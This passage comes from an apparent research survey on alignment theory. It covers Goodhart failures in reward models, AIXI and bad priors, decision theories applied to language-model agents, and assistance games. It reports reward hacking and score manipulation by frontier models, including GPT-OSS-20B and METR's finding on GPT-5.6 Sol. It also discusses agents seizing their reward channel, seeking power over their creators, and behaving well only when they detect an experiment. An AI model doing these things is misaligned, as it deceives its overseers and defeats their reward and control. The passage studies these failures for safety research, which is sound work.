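This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. In the earlier example with β = 0.4 and d = 4.48, four rounds would add 0.4 × 4.48 × log 4 = 2.48 to the peak score of 1.79. The regressional loss, which α captures, would remain. A large recovery would therefore be evidence that noise is not the main cause.

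An improvement from fresh labels would not rule out causal Goodhart, because those labels would also teach a proxy that padded answers are no better. To distinguish causal from extremal Goodhart, researchers could add empty sentences to answers of ordinary length, keeping them within the range the proxy learned from. If the proxy score rises and the gold score doesn't, the error is causal. If the two scores diverge only for answers longer than any in the training data, it is extremal. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the closest existing work, trains a reward model to separate features that matter for quality from features that only accompany it. Policies trained with this model beat those trained with ordinary reward models, whose gold scores fell during training. That suggests spurious features cause some of the harm, but a reward model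 that was better for any other reason might have helped too.

Evaluators have observed adversarial Goodhart in frontier models but have not measured how it grows with optimization. It can be hard to distinguish from causal Goodhart, since a model may repeat a trick that training happened to reward without understanding how the scoring works. Evaluators can test for this by changing the scoring so that the trick no longer raises the score, telling the model, and seeing whether it stops. A model that is repeating a habit will continue, as GPT-OSS-20B did when it fetched the useless key, while one that is trying to raise its score will look for another way to do so. The second model would also have a reason to behave well whenever it recognized the experiment, so failing to find adversarial Goodhart would be less informative than finding it.

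## AIXI, the ideal agent with a universal prior

An ideal recommender serving a new reader has no causal graph or measured scores to start from, so it needs a rule for forming beliefs and a rule for acting on them. AIXI provides both. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) builds AIXI by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with the usual rule of maximizing expected reward.

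### A prior over every computable world

In the 1960s Solomonoff asked how to predict a sequence without knowing what process produces it. His answer uses a universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program. Suppose the machine reads its program from a series of coin flips. The flips spell out a particular program p of ℓ(p) bits with probability 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, which is 1/8 for three bits and 1/32 for five. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the machine prints something beginning with x:

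M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts only the flips that the machine reads before it finishes printing x. A short program can print a million zeros, but a program for a million random digits usually has to contain them. The prior therefore favours regular sequences while giving every computable sequence some weight.

An agent also acts, so Hutter replaces sequences with environments. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept (an observation together with a reward) after any history of actions and percepts. AIXI's beliefs are a weighted mixture of all computable environments,

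ξ = Σ<sub>ν</sub> 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup> ν,

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

### The equation

Let W(e<sub>1</sub>…e<sub>m</sub> | a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>) be the total weight of the programs that would answer the actions a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub> with the percepts e<sub>1</sub>…e<sub>m</sub>. For an agent that lives for m rounds, AIXI's action in round t is

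a<sub>t</sub> = argmax<sub>a<sub>t</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>t</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>m</sub></sub> (r<sub>t</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) W(e<sub>1</sub>…e<sub>m</sub> | a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The first t − 1 actions and percepts have already happened, and AIXI learns from them by excluding from W any program that would have produced a different past. The bracket adds up the future rewards. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max assumes that AIXI will choose its best action in that later round, given what it has seen by then. The argmax picks the first action of the best such plan.

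Suppose that only two environments are possible and the agent pulls a red or a blue lever each round. Red always gives a reward of 0.5. In the poor world, whose shortest program has three bits, blue gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. In the rich world, whose shortest program has five bits, blue always gives a reward of 1. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent starts out 80% confident that it is in the poor world, and it expects an average reward of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 from blue.

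If the agent pulls blue and receives 1, the poor world's weight becomes 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32, while the rich world's stays at 1/32. The two worlds are now equally likely, even though the rich world's program is two bits longer, and blue's expected payment rises to 0.625. If blue pays nothing, the agent can rule out the rich world.

Whether the agent tries blue depends on how many rounds it has. With two rounds, pulling red twice earns 1.00, and trying blue first earns 0.95 on average. With three rounds, pulling red every time earns 1.50, and trying blue first earns 1.54 on average. The agent doesn't need a separate rule for exploration, because the later maximizations already include the value of what it might learn.

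### What AIXI takes for granted

Hutter assumes only that the environment follows a computable probability distribution. The environment can change over time, depend on its whole history and contain other computable learners. By comparison, an analyst who draws a causal influence diagram has to know which variables affect which.

The assumptions about the agent are much stronger. AIXI is uncomputable because it sums over infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can identify all those that run forever without printing anything more. Hutter also defines a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to a length l and a running time t, but it needs computation of the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup> times t for programs of up to 100 bits.

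AIXI is also separate from its environment. Hutter models the two as machines with "mutually inaccessible" work tapes that exchange only actions and percepts. He makes the reward part of the percept because, in his view, people will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good.

These assumptions about the agent conflict with the assumption that the world is computable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an environment containing another AIXI falls outside the class of environments AIXI considers, because AIXI is uncomputable. For the same reason, AIXI could not exist in any of the computable worlds it considers.

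### Priors that prevent learning

The choice of universal machine matters little for prediction, because any such machine can imitate another using an interpreter of fixed length. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) note that changing the machine changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant. They show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, can lock AIXI into almost any computable policy, such as always pulling the red lever. The prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows the policy, but permanently gives zero reward after the agent departs from it. It gives ξ itself a weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the first environment has 10/11 of the total weight. If reward per round is at most 1, the expected reward from pulling blue is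 at most 1/11, or about 0.09 per round, compared with 0.5 for red. AIXI therefore never pulls blue, even if blue would always give a reward of 1.

Experience can't correct the belief because, as long as AIXI pulls red, both parts of the prior predict the same percepts, so the threat keeps its 10/11 weight. AIXI will deviate from the policy only if the policy's expected reward falls to around ε or below.

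The defence that nobody would choose such a machine is weak, because the machine behind this prior needs only about four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The ordinary machine needs a description of the policy to imitate it in return, and "always pull red" is short. Leike and Hutter add that requiring short interpreters would only move the problem to the choice of reference machine.

In the lever example, their indifference prior would instead use a machine that decides, round by round, whether to swap the levers based on the first bits of each program. Averaged over all programs, the two levers look identical, so an agent with a fixed lifetime has no reason to prefer either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

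The results also affect a proposed measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of a policy π as its average performance over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup> V<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup>,

where V<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup> is the expected reward of π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, provided that the measure and the agent use the same machine. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI's score on the original measure can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. On a suitably rigged measure, a policy of doing nothing can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

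Leike and Hutter go through the other senses in which AIXI might be optimal:

| Standard | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | every policy meets it |
| Highest Legg-Hutter score | best weighted average over environments | depends on the machine |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | performance approaches the best possible in every environment | no policy meets it |
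| Weak asymptotic optimality | the average shortfall approaches zero in every environment | AIXI fails, but an agent with extra exploration meets it |

The extra exploration needed to meet the last standard makes BayesExp try actions that it knows are very likely to be dangerous or to lose reward. An agent can even meet the standard by falling into a trap it cannot leave, since every policy is optimal once its actions make no difference.

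These proofs show that bad priors exist, but they don't show that a reasonable choice of machine would produce one. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a reasonable machine. Until someone does, AIXI can be called optimal only relative to its own prior.

### Seizing the reward signal

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose what it perceives. In the lever example, it could be a third lever that gives no reward when pulled but sets every later reward to 1. Over ten rounds, an agent that pulls it in the first round collects 9, compared with 5 from the red lever.

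Any agent, not only AIXI, will pull the lever if it knows about it and plans to maximize the number it receives. An influence diagram shows the same problem, because a path runs from the decision through the reward channel to the utility. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent seeking knowledge would leave the box alone, since an agent that writes its own percepts learns nothing from them.

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent would discover such opportunities for itself. Suppose an operator types in scores that reach the agent through a wire. The agent's records fit equally well with the hypothesis that its reward is what the operator types and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever arrives through the wire. A good planner has reason to test these hypotheses by interfering with the wire, and it will learn that its reward is whatever arrives. *Value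 Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites this work for the claim that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

A universal prior helps this argument because it makes the agent consider both hypotheses. For other agents, we have to assume that they would think of the second hypothesis and plan well enough to test it. Those assumptions are weaker than AIXI's, but a trained system may not satisfy them. It may not pursue reward at all, like the recommender that learned to seek videos. METR found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that a real model can manipulate a score, but not that it does so for the reasons AIXI would.

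### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI mainly to show what a theory leaves out when it puts the agent outside the world. They divide the missing problems into four areas:

- An agent that is part of the world has no ready-made function from its actions to their results. This makes it hard to say what would follow from an action the agent will not take, a puzzle that decision theorists have studied at length.
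- The agent is smaller than the world it has to model, and the world contains the agent.
- It may need to build or become a more capable successor, and to make sure that the successor keeps its goals.
- Its own parts may work towards different ends.

None of these problems depends on AIXI, and AIXI's definition leaves out all four. For example, an agent whose job is to free disk space on the server it runs on could delete a file that its own program needs. In its place, AIXI could learn that certain commands lead to low reward, or that its percepts might stop. But none of its hypotheses allows a command to change the calculation that chooses its next action, because AIXI's definition places that calculation outside the environment. The analyst who draws an influence diagram avoids this difficulty because she is outside the system and can include the file as another node.

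The comparison with AIXI is still useful because each problem corresponds to an assumption that researchers can try to remove from an otherwise exact theory, and some current work does this.

### A prior that others might manipulate

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior could be dangerous. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere bases important decisions on a universal prior. They could then arrange for part of their universe to reproduce the data that person has seen, followed by false predictions that serve their ends.

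Past data can't distinguish such a program from an honest one, because the two make the same predictions until the false ones begin. Their relative weight therefore depends only on their lengths. If the manipulative program were 10 bits shorter, it would have 1,024 times the weight. Christiano thought it might well be shorter, since an honest program has to specify where in its universe the data come from, while the simulated beings could pick out the data that matter most to the person making the decisions.

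This argument needs the universal prior but not the rest of AIXI, so it would apply equally to a forecaster who used Solomonoff's M and never acted. The argument also needs unlimited computation, since the predictor has to run the simulated universes. A prior that penalized long running times as well as long programs would give those universes much less weight. Nobody can compute the relevant program lengths, so we can only guess whether the manipulators would win.

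The argument is hard to apply to trained networks, which do not search over all programs. The closest parallel is Demski and Garrabrant's concern that a search through a rich enough space will find programs with aims of their own. That concern doesn't depend on simulated universes or on Christiano being right about the prior.

### Blueprint, foil or yardstick

Researchers are still proving new theorems about AIXI and its variants, although nobody has built it.

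Wyeth and Hutter treat AIXI as a design that needs changes. They replace the sum of rewards with any continuous function of the history of actions and percepts, partly because alignment may call for utility functions that users can specify. They prove that an optimal policy still exists.

The change requires deciding how AIXI should treat programs that stop producing output, which leave some probability unassigned. Researchers usually interpret this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. They then evaluate each policy under the worst-case assignment of the missing probability.

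The choice between these interpretations can change the best action. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. The reward in round t is weighted by 2<sup>−t</sup>. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end of a run means death. If it means ignorance, the worst the agent can assume is a reward of 1 in every round from then on, because this example has no lower reward. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. If 0 were also a possible reward, the two interpretations would give the same values.

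Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory, and say that nothing in the ignorance interpretation itself justifies assuming the worst. Their change also doesn't remove the delusion box problem, because the new utility still depends on what the agent perceives. An agent that wants to see a tidy room could put a picture of one in front of its camera.

Meulemans and colleagues first contrast their agent with AIXI, then build on AIXI's design. Their agent assigns probabilities to whole "universes" that include the agent's own behaviour, so it predicts its actions along with its percepts. This requires a set of hypotheses rich enough to include agents that reason with the same set. One way to get such a set is to use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. A program could query the oracle about its own next output and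 then output the opposite. Either fixed answer would be wrong, so in this case the oracle answers at random. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that can reason about agents that use it.

They prove that when such agents interact, their predictions become accurate, and each agent eventually does nearly the best it can given its own beliefs. But those beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Dogmatic priors may be an even greater danger for these agents, because an agent that models itself can take a departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues also use a dogmatic prior to show that agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach the best policy, which disproves an earlier conjecture about a variant called Self-AIXI.

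Their theory removes the boundary between agent and world but still assumes unlimited computation. All the agents must also share the same oracle, which in effect settles their beliefs about one another in advance. How an agent could safely rewrite itself remains an open question. Meulemans and colleagues note that current language models also predict both actions and observations, but they say it is an open problem whether training such models can approximate ideal Bayesian prediction.

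In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on a single scale, the Legg-Hutter score, with AIXI at the top. They count a system as superintelligent, roughly, if it outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They say they do not use the score literally, which would be impossible because it is uncomputable.

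Genewein and colleagues also offer a tentative argument for AIXI as a blueprint. Training a large network to predict text resembles a limited form of Solomonoff's prediction, and adding planning would bring the system closer to AIXI. They call the arguments for this view neither complete nor conclusive, and acknowledge that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

Leike and Hutter's results limit what the scale can show, because changing the universal machine can move a policy from near the top to near the bottom. Genewein and colleagues note that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, and they accept that it may matter in practice, but this understates its effect on agents' rankings. The upper bound also rules out very little, since Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, for instance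 by storing AIXI's choices for enough of the early rounds in a table. But no algorithm can compute the table's entries, and AIXI's place at the top of the scale gives no estimate of how close a system that people could build would come.

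## Updateless and functional decision theory and language-model agents

AIXI assumes that the agent is separate from its environment, which is false when someone has predicted the agent's choice or runs a copy of the agent. Such cases were once mostly thought experiments, but a developer can copy a language model or run it in advance to predict its choice.

### What each theory holds fixed

Four decision theories tell an agent to maximize expected utility, but they differ on how it should imagine taking an act.

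Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as evidence about the world. It values act a after observation x at E[U | A = a, x], which retains every correlation between the act and the world, whatever its cause. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the act as an intervention and values it at E[U | do(A = a), x].

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third rule in *Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function F, which a predictor or a copy of the agent may also compute. The value of an action a is the expected utility if F outputs a on input x, written E[U | do(F(x) = a)]. They compare the agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

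Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of a forum post by Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent picks the policy that looks best given the beliefs it held before observing anything, then follows it.

| Theory | What the agent varies | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | the act and everything the act is evidence about | its observations and all correlations |
| CDT | the act and its effects | everything the act does not cause |
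| FDT | the output of its decision function and whatever depends on that output | everything else |
| UDT | its whole policy and whatever depends on that policy | its beliefs before any observation |

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already left. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes.

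EDT and FDT agents let the prediction vary with the choice:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for EDT's first figure, but their own probabilities give $990,000. A CDT agent treats the contents of the box as fixed. If the box is full with probability p, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so the agent takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

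The conflict arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If its accuracy is R, EDT recommends taking one box when 1,000,000R > 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000, which means R > 0.5005.

A similar conflict arises in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two agents who reason identically choose in separate rooms. Cooperating gives the other player $1,000,000, and defecting gives the defector $1,000. CDT agents defect and get $1,000 each, while EDT and FDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

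Yudkowsky and Soares use a blackmail letter to show how EDT differs from FDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying does not remove any termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse. If the chance of termites is 1% (an invented figure), a person who always pays such letters loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while a person who always refuses loses $10,000.

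### Choosing before the coin lands

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. In the version Dai wrote as a short program, an agent has $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
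|---|---|---|---|
| pay on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| refuse on heads | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The table assumes a perfect predictor. After seeing heads, the agent can only lose by paying. The LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A UDT agent pays because it still gives the tails outcome half the weight. An FDT agent also pays, provided it models the prediction as depending on its decision function.

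Dai's original algorithm chose an output only for the input it had received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version that first scores every policy f,

EU(f) = Σ<sub>h</sub> M(f, h) U(h),

where h is a possible history of the world and M(f, h) is its probability if the agent follows f. The agent then applies the best policy to its input. This helps copies that have to coordinate. Suppose two copies win $10 if they pull different levers, and one sees a red light and the other a blue one. A copy that thinks only about its own colour has no reason to prefer left or right, so both may pull the same lever. The policy "left on red, right on blue" always wins.

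### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

Neither theory became a program that anyone could run on ordinary problems. Dai's algorithm S considers a list of programs that might describe the world, each of which may call S. For each possible output, S has to estimate how those programs would run if it returned that output. A "mathematical intuition subroutine" makes these estimates, but Dai leaves its design as an open problem.

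The difficulty is that S is a fixed program. If it in fact refuses to pay on heads, then "S pays on heads" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159", and in standard logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz applies this to Newcomb's problem. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then supposing that it recommends two would let us derive that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. A theory of logical counterfactuals would specify which of these conclusions to draw.

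Yudkowsky and Soares first write functional decision theory (FDT) with an operator for supposing that a mathematical sentence is true, then say it isn't clear how to define that operator. They instead give the agent a graph showing what depends on the output of its decision function. They can draw this graph by hand for Newcomb's problem, but they call finding such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

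They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But the predictor modelled the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently, which is the original problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. This shows that people have workable heuristics, but a programmer needs to know what those heuristics are.

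Only an agent deliberating about its own output needs logical counterfactuals. A developer comparing agents from the outside can build two, let the predictor examine each, and see which earns more. Both runs actually happen, so she doesn't have to suppose anything impossible.

### The philosophers' objections

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, thinks the theory is wrong. In one of his cases, a blackmail victim can avoid ruin by paying $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never face such a situation again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse because people who refuse rarely receive such demands, but Schwarz objects that this victim has already received one.

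Whether an FDT agent pays depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts its response. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000, paying the blackmailer costs $1, and he targets people he expects to pay, with error rate ε. Refusing then costs $1,000,000ε on average, and paying costs $(1 − ε). Refusing is better only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases, so an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who is 99% accurate.

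*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which the predictor is too accurate for this escape to work. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb because a predictor simulated the agent and concluded that it would take Right. She would not have put the bomb there if she had predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends Left, although the agent can see the bomb and will burn to death. Before the prediction is made, a policy of taking Left carries a 10<sup>−24</sup> risk of death, which is worth accepting to save $100 unless death is at least as bad as losing 10<sup>26</sup> dollars.

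This violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent certain of the result of every available act should choose the act with the highest utility. Defenders of FDT answer that following the principle can leave an agent worse off. Suppose a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 in town. Once he is in town, paying is a certain loss, so a traveller who follows Guaranteed Payoffs won't pay. A driver who can predict this will leave him to die.

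The reply shows that following the principle can leave an agent much worse off, but the bomb case is still hard to accept. Schwarz judges a theory by how well an agent does in a given situation, however the situation arose, while Yudkowsky and Soares also count how often an agent's way of deciding gets it into bad situations. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

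Taking into account which situations an agent gets into does not always favour FDT. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, while a CDT agent in his position has none and lives better. A commenter argued that the story becomes contradictory if each generation's choice exactly matches the last. Schwarz replied that he meant the match to be imperfect and saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

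He concedes that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT, but he would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others. If each twin valued the other's money as much as her own, both would cooperate under CDT. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* also moves the dispute outside decision theory, by treating FDT's recommendations as a way of cooperating with one's past self.

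### Dai's open puzzles

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023), the originator of UDT wrote that he was unsure whether it was even on the right track. He listed seven problems:

- Values that refer to oneself are unstable. A selfish agent that expects to have a copy would want the two to share, but each copy will later want everything.
- Agents may race to commit themselves before others do. The race extends to who reasons about whom first, and nobody knows how to make an agent updateless about the mathematical facts it learns by thinking.
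- UDT turns questions about which observer one is likely to be into questions of preference. Dai asks whether that is right, and where the preferences would come from.
- CDT agents can do better than UDT agents in a population made up mostly of UDT agents.
- Game theory becomes more confusing under UDT than it is for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people cannot do.
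- Logical conditionals and counterfactuals still lack a definition that leads to reasonable decisions.

We can work out the fourth puzzle with the twin dilemma's payoffs. Suppose 90% of players are UDT agents and nobody can tell who is who. If the UDT agents cooperate, they earn $900,000 each on average, while a CDT agent defects and earns $901,000. But if the UDT agents all defected too, everyone would get only $1,000.

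A commenter working on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning agents, disputed Dai's pessimism and said progress there supported the intuition behind UDT. In a three-player version of the dilemma, identical infra-Bayesian agents would all cooperate, though sufficiently different ones might all defect. Dai replied that he was comfortable calling most of the problems he had raised wide open.

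### When the agent is a language model

Language models fit some of these thought experiments better than people do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that interacting agents often run on the same model, or on models with overlapping training data. A developer who tests a model before release is also a predictor of its behaviour.

But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of one model can differ. Suppose a model takes one box with probability q, and the predictor fills the opaque box if a single test run takes one box. Once q is fixed, the two runs are independent. Learning that the real run took both boxes then tells us nothing new about the prediction, and even an EDT agent that knew its own q would take both. But average earnings are

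1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 1. The prediction depends on the model's policy, so this case suits a theory that evaluates whole policies, as UDT does.

The possibility of being in a test run can also lead CDT to recommend the same choice as its rivals. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) argues that near-perfect prediction of a person would require simulating the person's thoughts. If simulations are conscious, a participant can't tell whether she is the simulated person or the real one. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and wants the real one to get the money. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she is the real participant, taking one box loses her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it. Neal recommends taking both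 boxes if the predictor relies only on statistical patterns. A model that follows CDT but suspects it is in a test could therefore behave much like one that follows FDT.

### What models say and what they do

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues built a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems and studied what models say about them. Kundu and colleagues credit them with first establishing that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to EDT, and cite the same correlation from Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. This correlation doesn't show that EDT is right. Questions about what EDT recommends have correct answers, but experts disagree about whether to follow it, and more capable models may just have absorbed more of the writing in its favour.

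Kundu and colleagues tested nine models' choices in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, telling each model how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten answers for each setting. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from never to always, becoming complete at a score between 60% and 80% |
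| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | none at any score |
| GPT-4o | mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The models' written reasoning mostly appealed to self-interest, and hardly ever to the welfare of both players. Another language model checked the reasoning for 17 possible justifications. It found the argument that similar reasoners will make the same choice more often as similarity rose, in up to 96% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, as CDT recommends.

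However, some models responded to more than the evidence in the score. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. The choice of benchmark made little difference, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were only random noise. Some models also cooperated much less when the prompt described the same measure in terms of differences.

The score at which a model starts to cooperate does not identify its decision theory either. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let s be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Kundu and colleagues found that models most often assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. Cooperating is then worth 3s and defecting is worth 1, so an EDT agent cooperates when s exceeds 33%. A few models assumed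 instead that such a player would do the opposite of what they did, which makes defecting worth s + 5(1 − s) and raises the threshold to 71%. Claude's pattern fits neither calculation, because in both of them cooperating has its largest advantage when s is 100%.

Cooperation in this game also can't distinguish EDT from FDT, since both recommend it between sufficiently similar agents. A CDT agent that cared about the other player might cooperate too. The termite letter would be a better test of whether a model follows EDT or FDT, because EDT agents pay and FDT agents refuse, although a model may recognise the puzzle and repeat a published answer. The payoffs in these experiments are also only numbers in a prompt, so the choices may not carry over to cases where the model's actions have consequences. A model may also have no underlying decision theory, since it could reason differently about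 problems involving boxes and problems involving contracts.

### What training rewards

A model's opinions and its choices in a game do not show which behaviour its training reinforced. A developer could train the earlier model, which takes one box with probability q, by reinforcing each choice according to what it earned. If the prediction comes from a separate test run, the opaque box is full just as often when the model takes both boxes as when it takes one. Taking both therefore earns $1,000 more on average, so training lowers q. If q falls from 0.9 to 0, average earnings fall from $900,100 to $1,000.

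Either of two changes would reverse this result. The developer could give the test run and the real run the same random numbers, so that their choices always match. Runs that take one box would then earn $1,000,000, and runs that take both would earn $1,000. Or she could train several versions of the model, let each face predictions of its own behaviour, and keep the version with the highest average earnings. Both changes would make training favour one-boxing, whether or not the model could explain any decision theory.

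For the twin dilemma, she could also use Schwarz's remedy and reward each copy for the pair's total earnings. Whatever the other copy does, cooperating then adds $1,000,000 to the total and forgoes $1,000, so training would favour cooperation even if the copies chose independently.

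## Assistance games as a design and as a way to analyse human feedback

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up a game in which a person and a machine, like the twins with pooled earnings, receive the same reward. Only the person knows what it depends on. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. It has three main parts:

- A human H and a machine M act in a shared world whose state s changes with their actions.
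- A parameter θ describes what the human wants. Both players know the prior distribution of θ, but only the human observes its value.
- In each round, both players receive the reward r(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>M</sub>; θ), where a<sub>H</sub> and a<sub>M</sub> are their actions.

The best pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of these rewards, usually with less weight on later rounds. The machine's only goal is the human's goal, which it has to learn, so it has no separate goal to protect.

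### Why teaching and asking pay

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She goes first and can make two of one kind or one of each. The machine then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the machine would make two staples. A machine expecting this would infer that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, the machine infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the machine's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly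 0.45 and 0.55. Teaching the machine this way raises the expected total only slightly in this example, from 69.0 to 69.3.

The machine has a similar reason to ask about θ. With no information, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 whatever θ is. If it could learn θ first, its output would be worth 67.8 on average, so it should ask if asking reduces the reward by less than 17.8. The shared reward makes both teaching and asking worthwhile, so nobody has to program the players to do either.

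### The off switch

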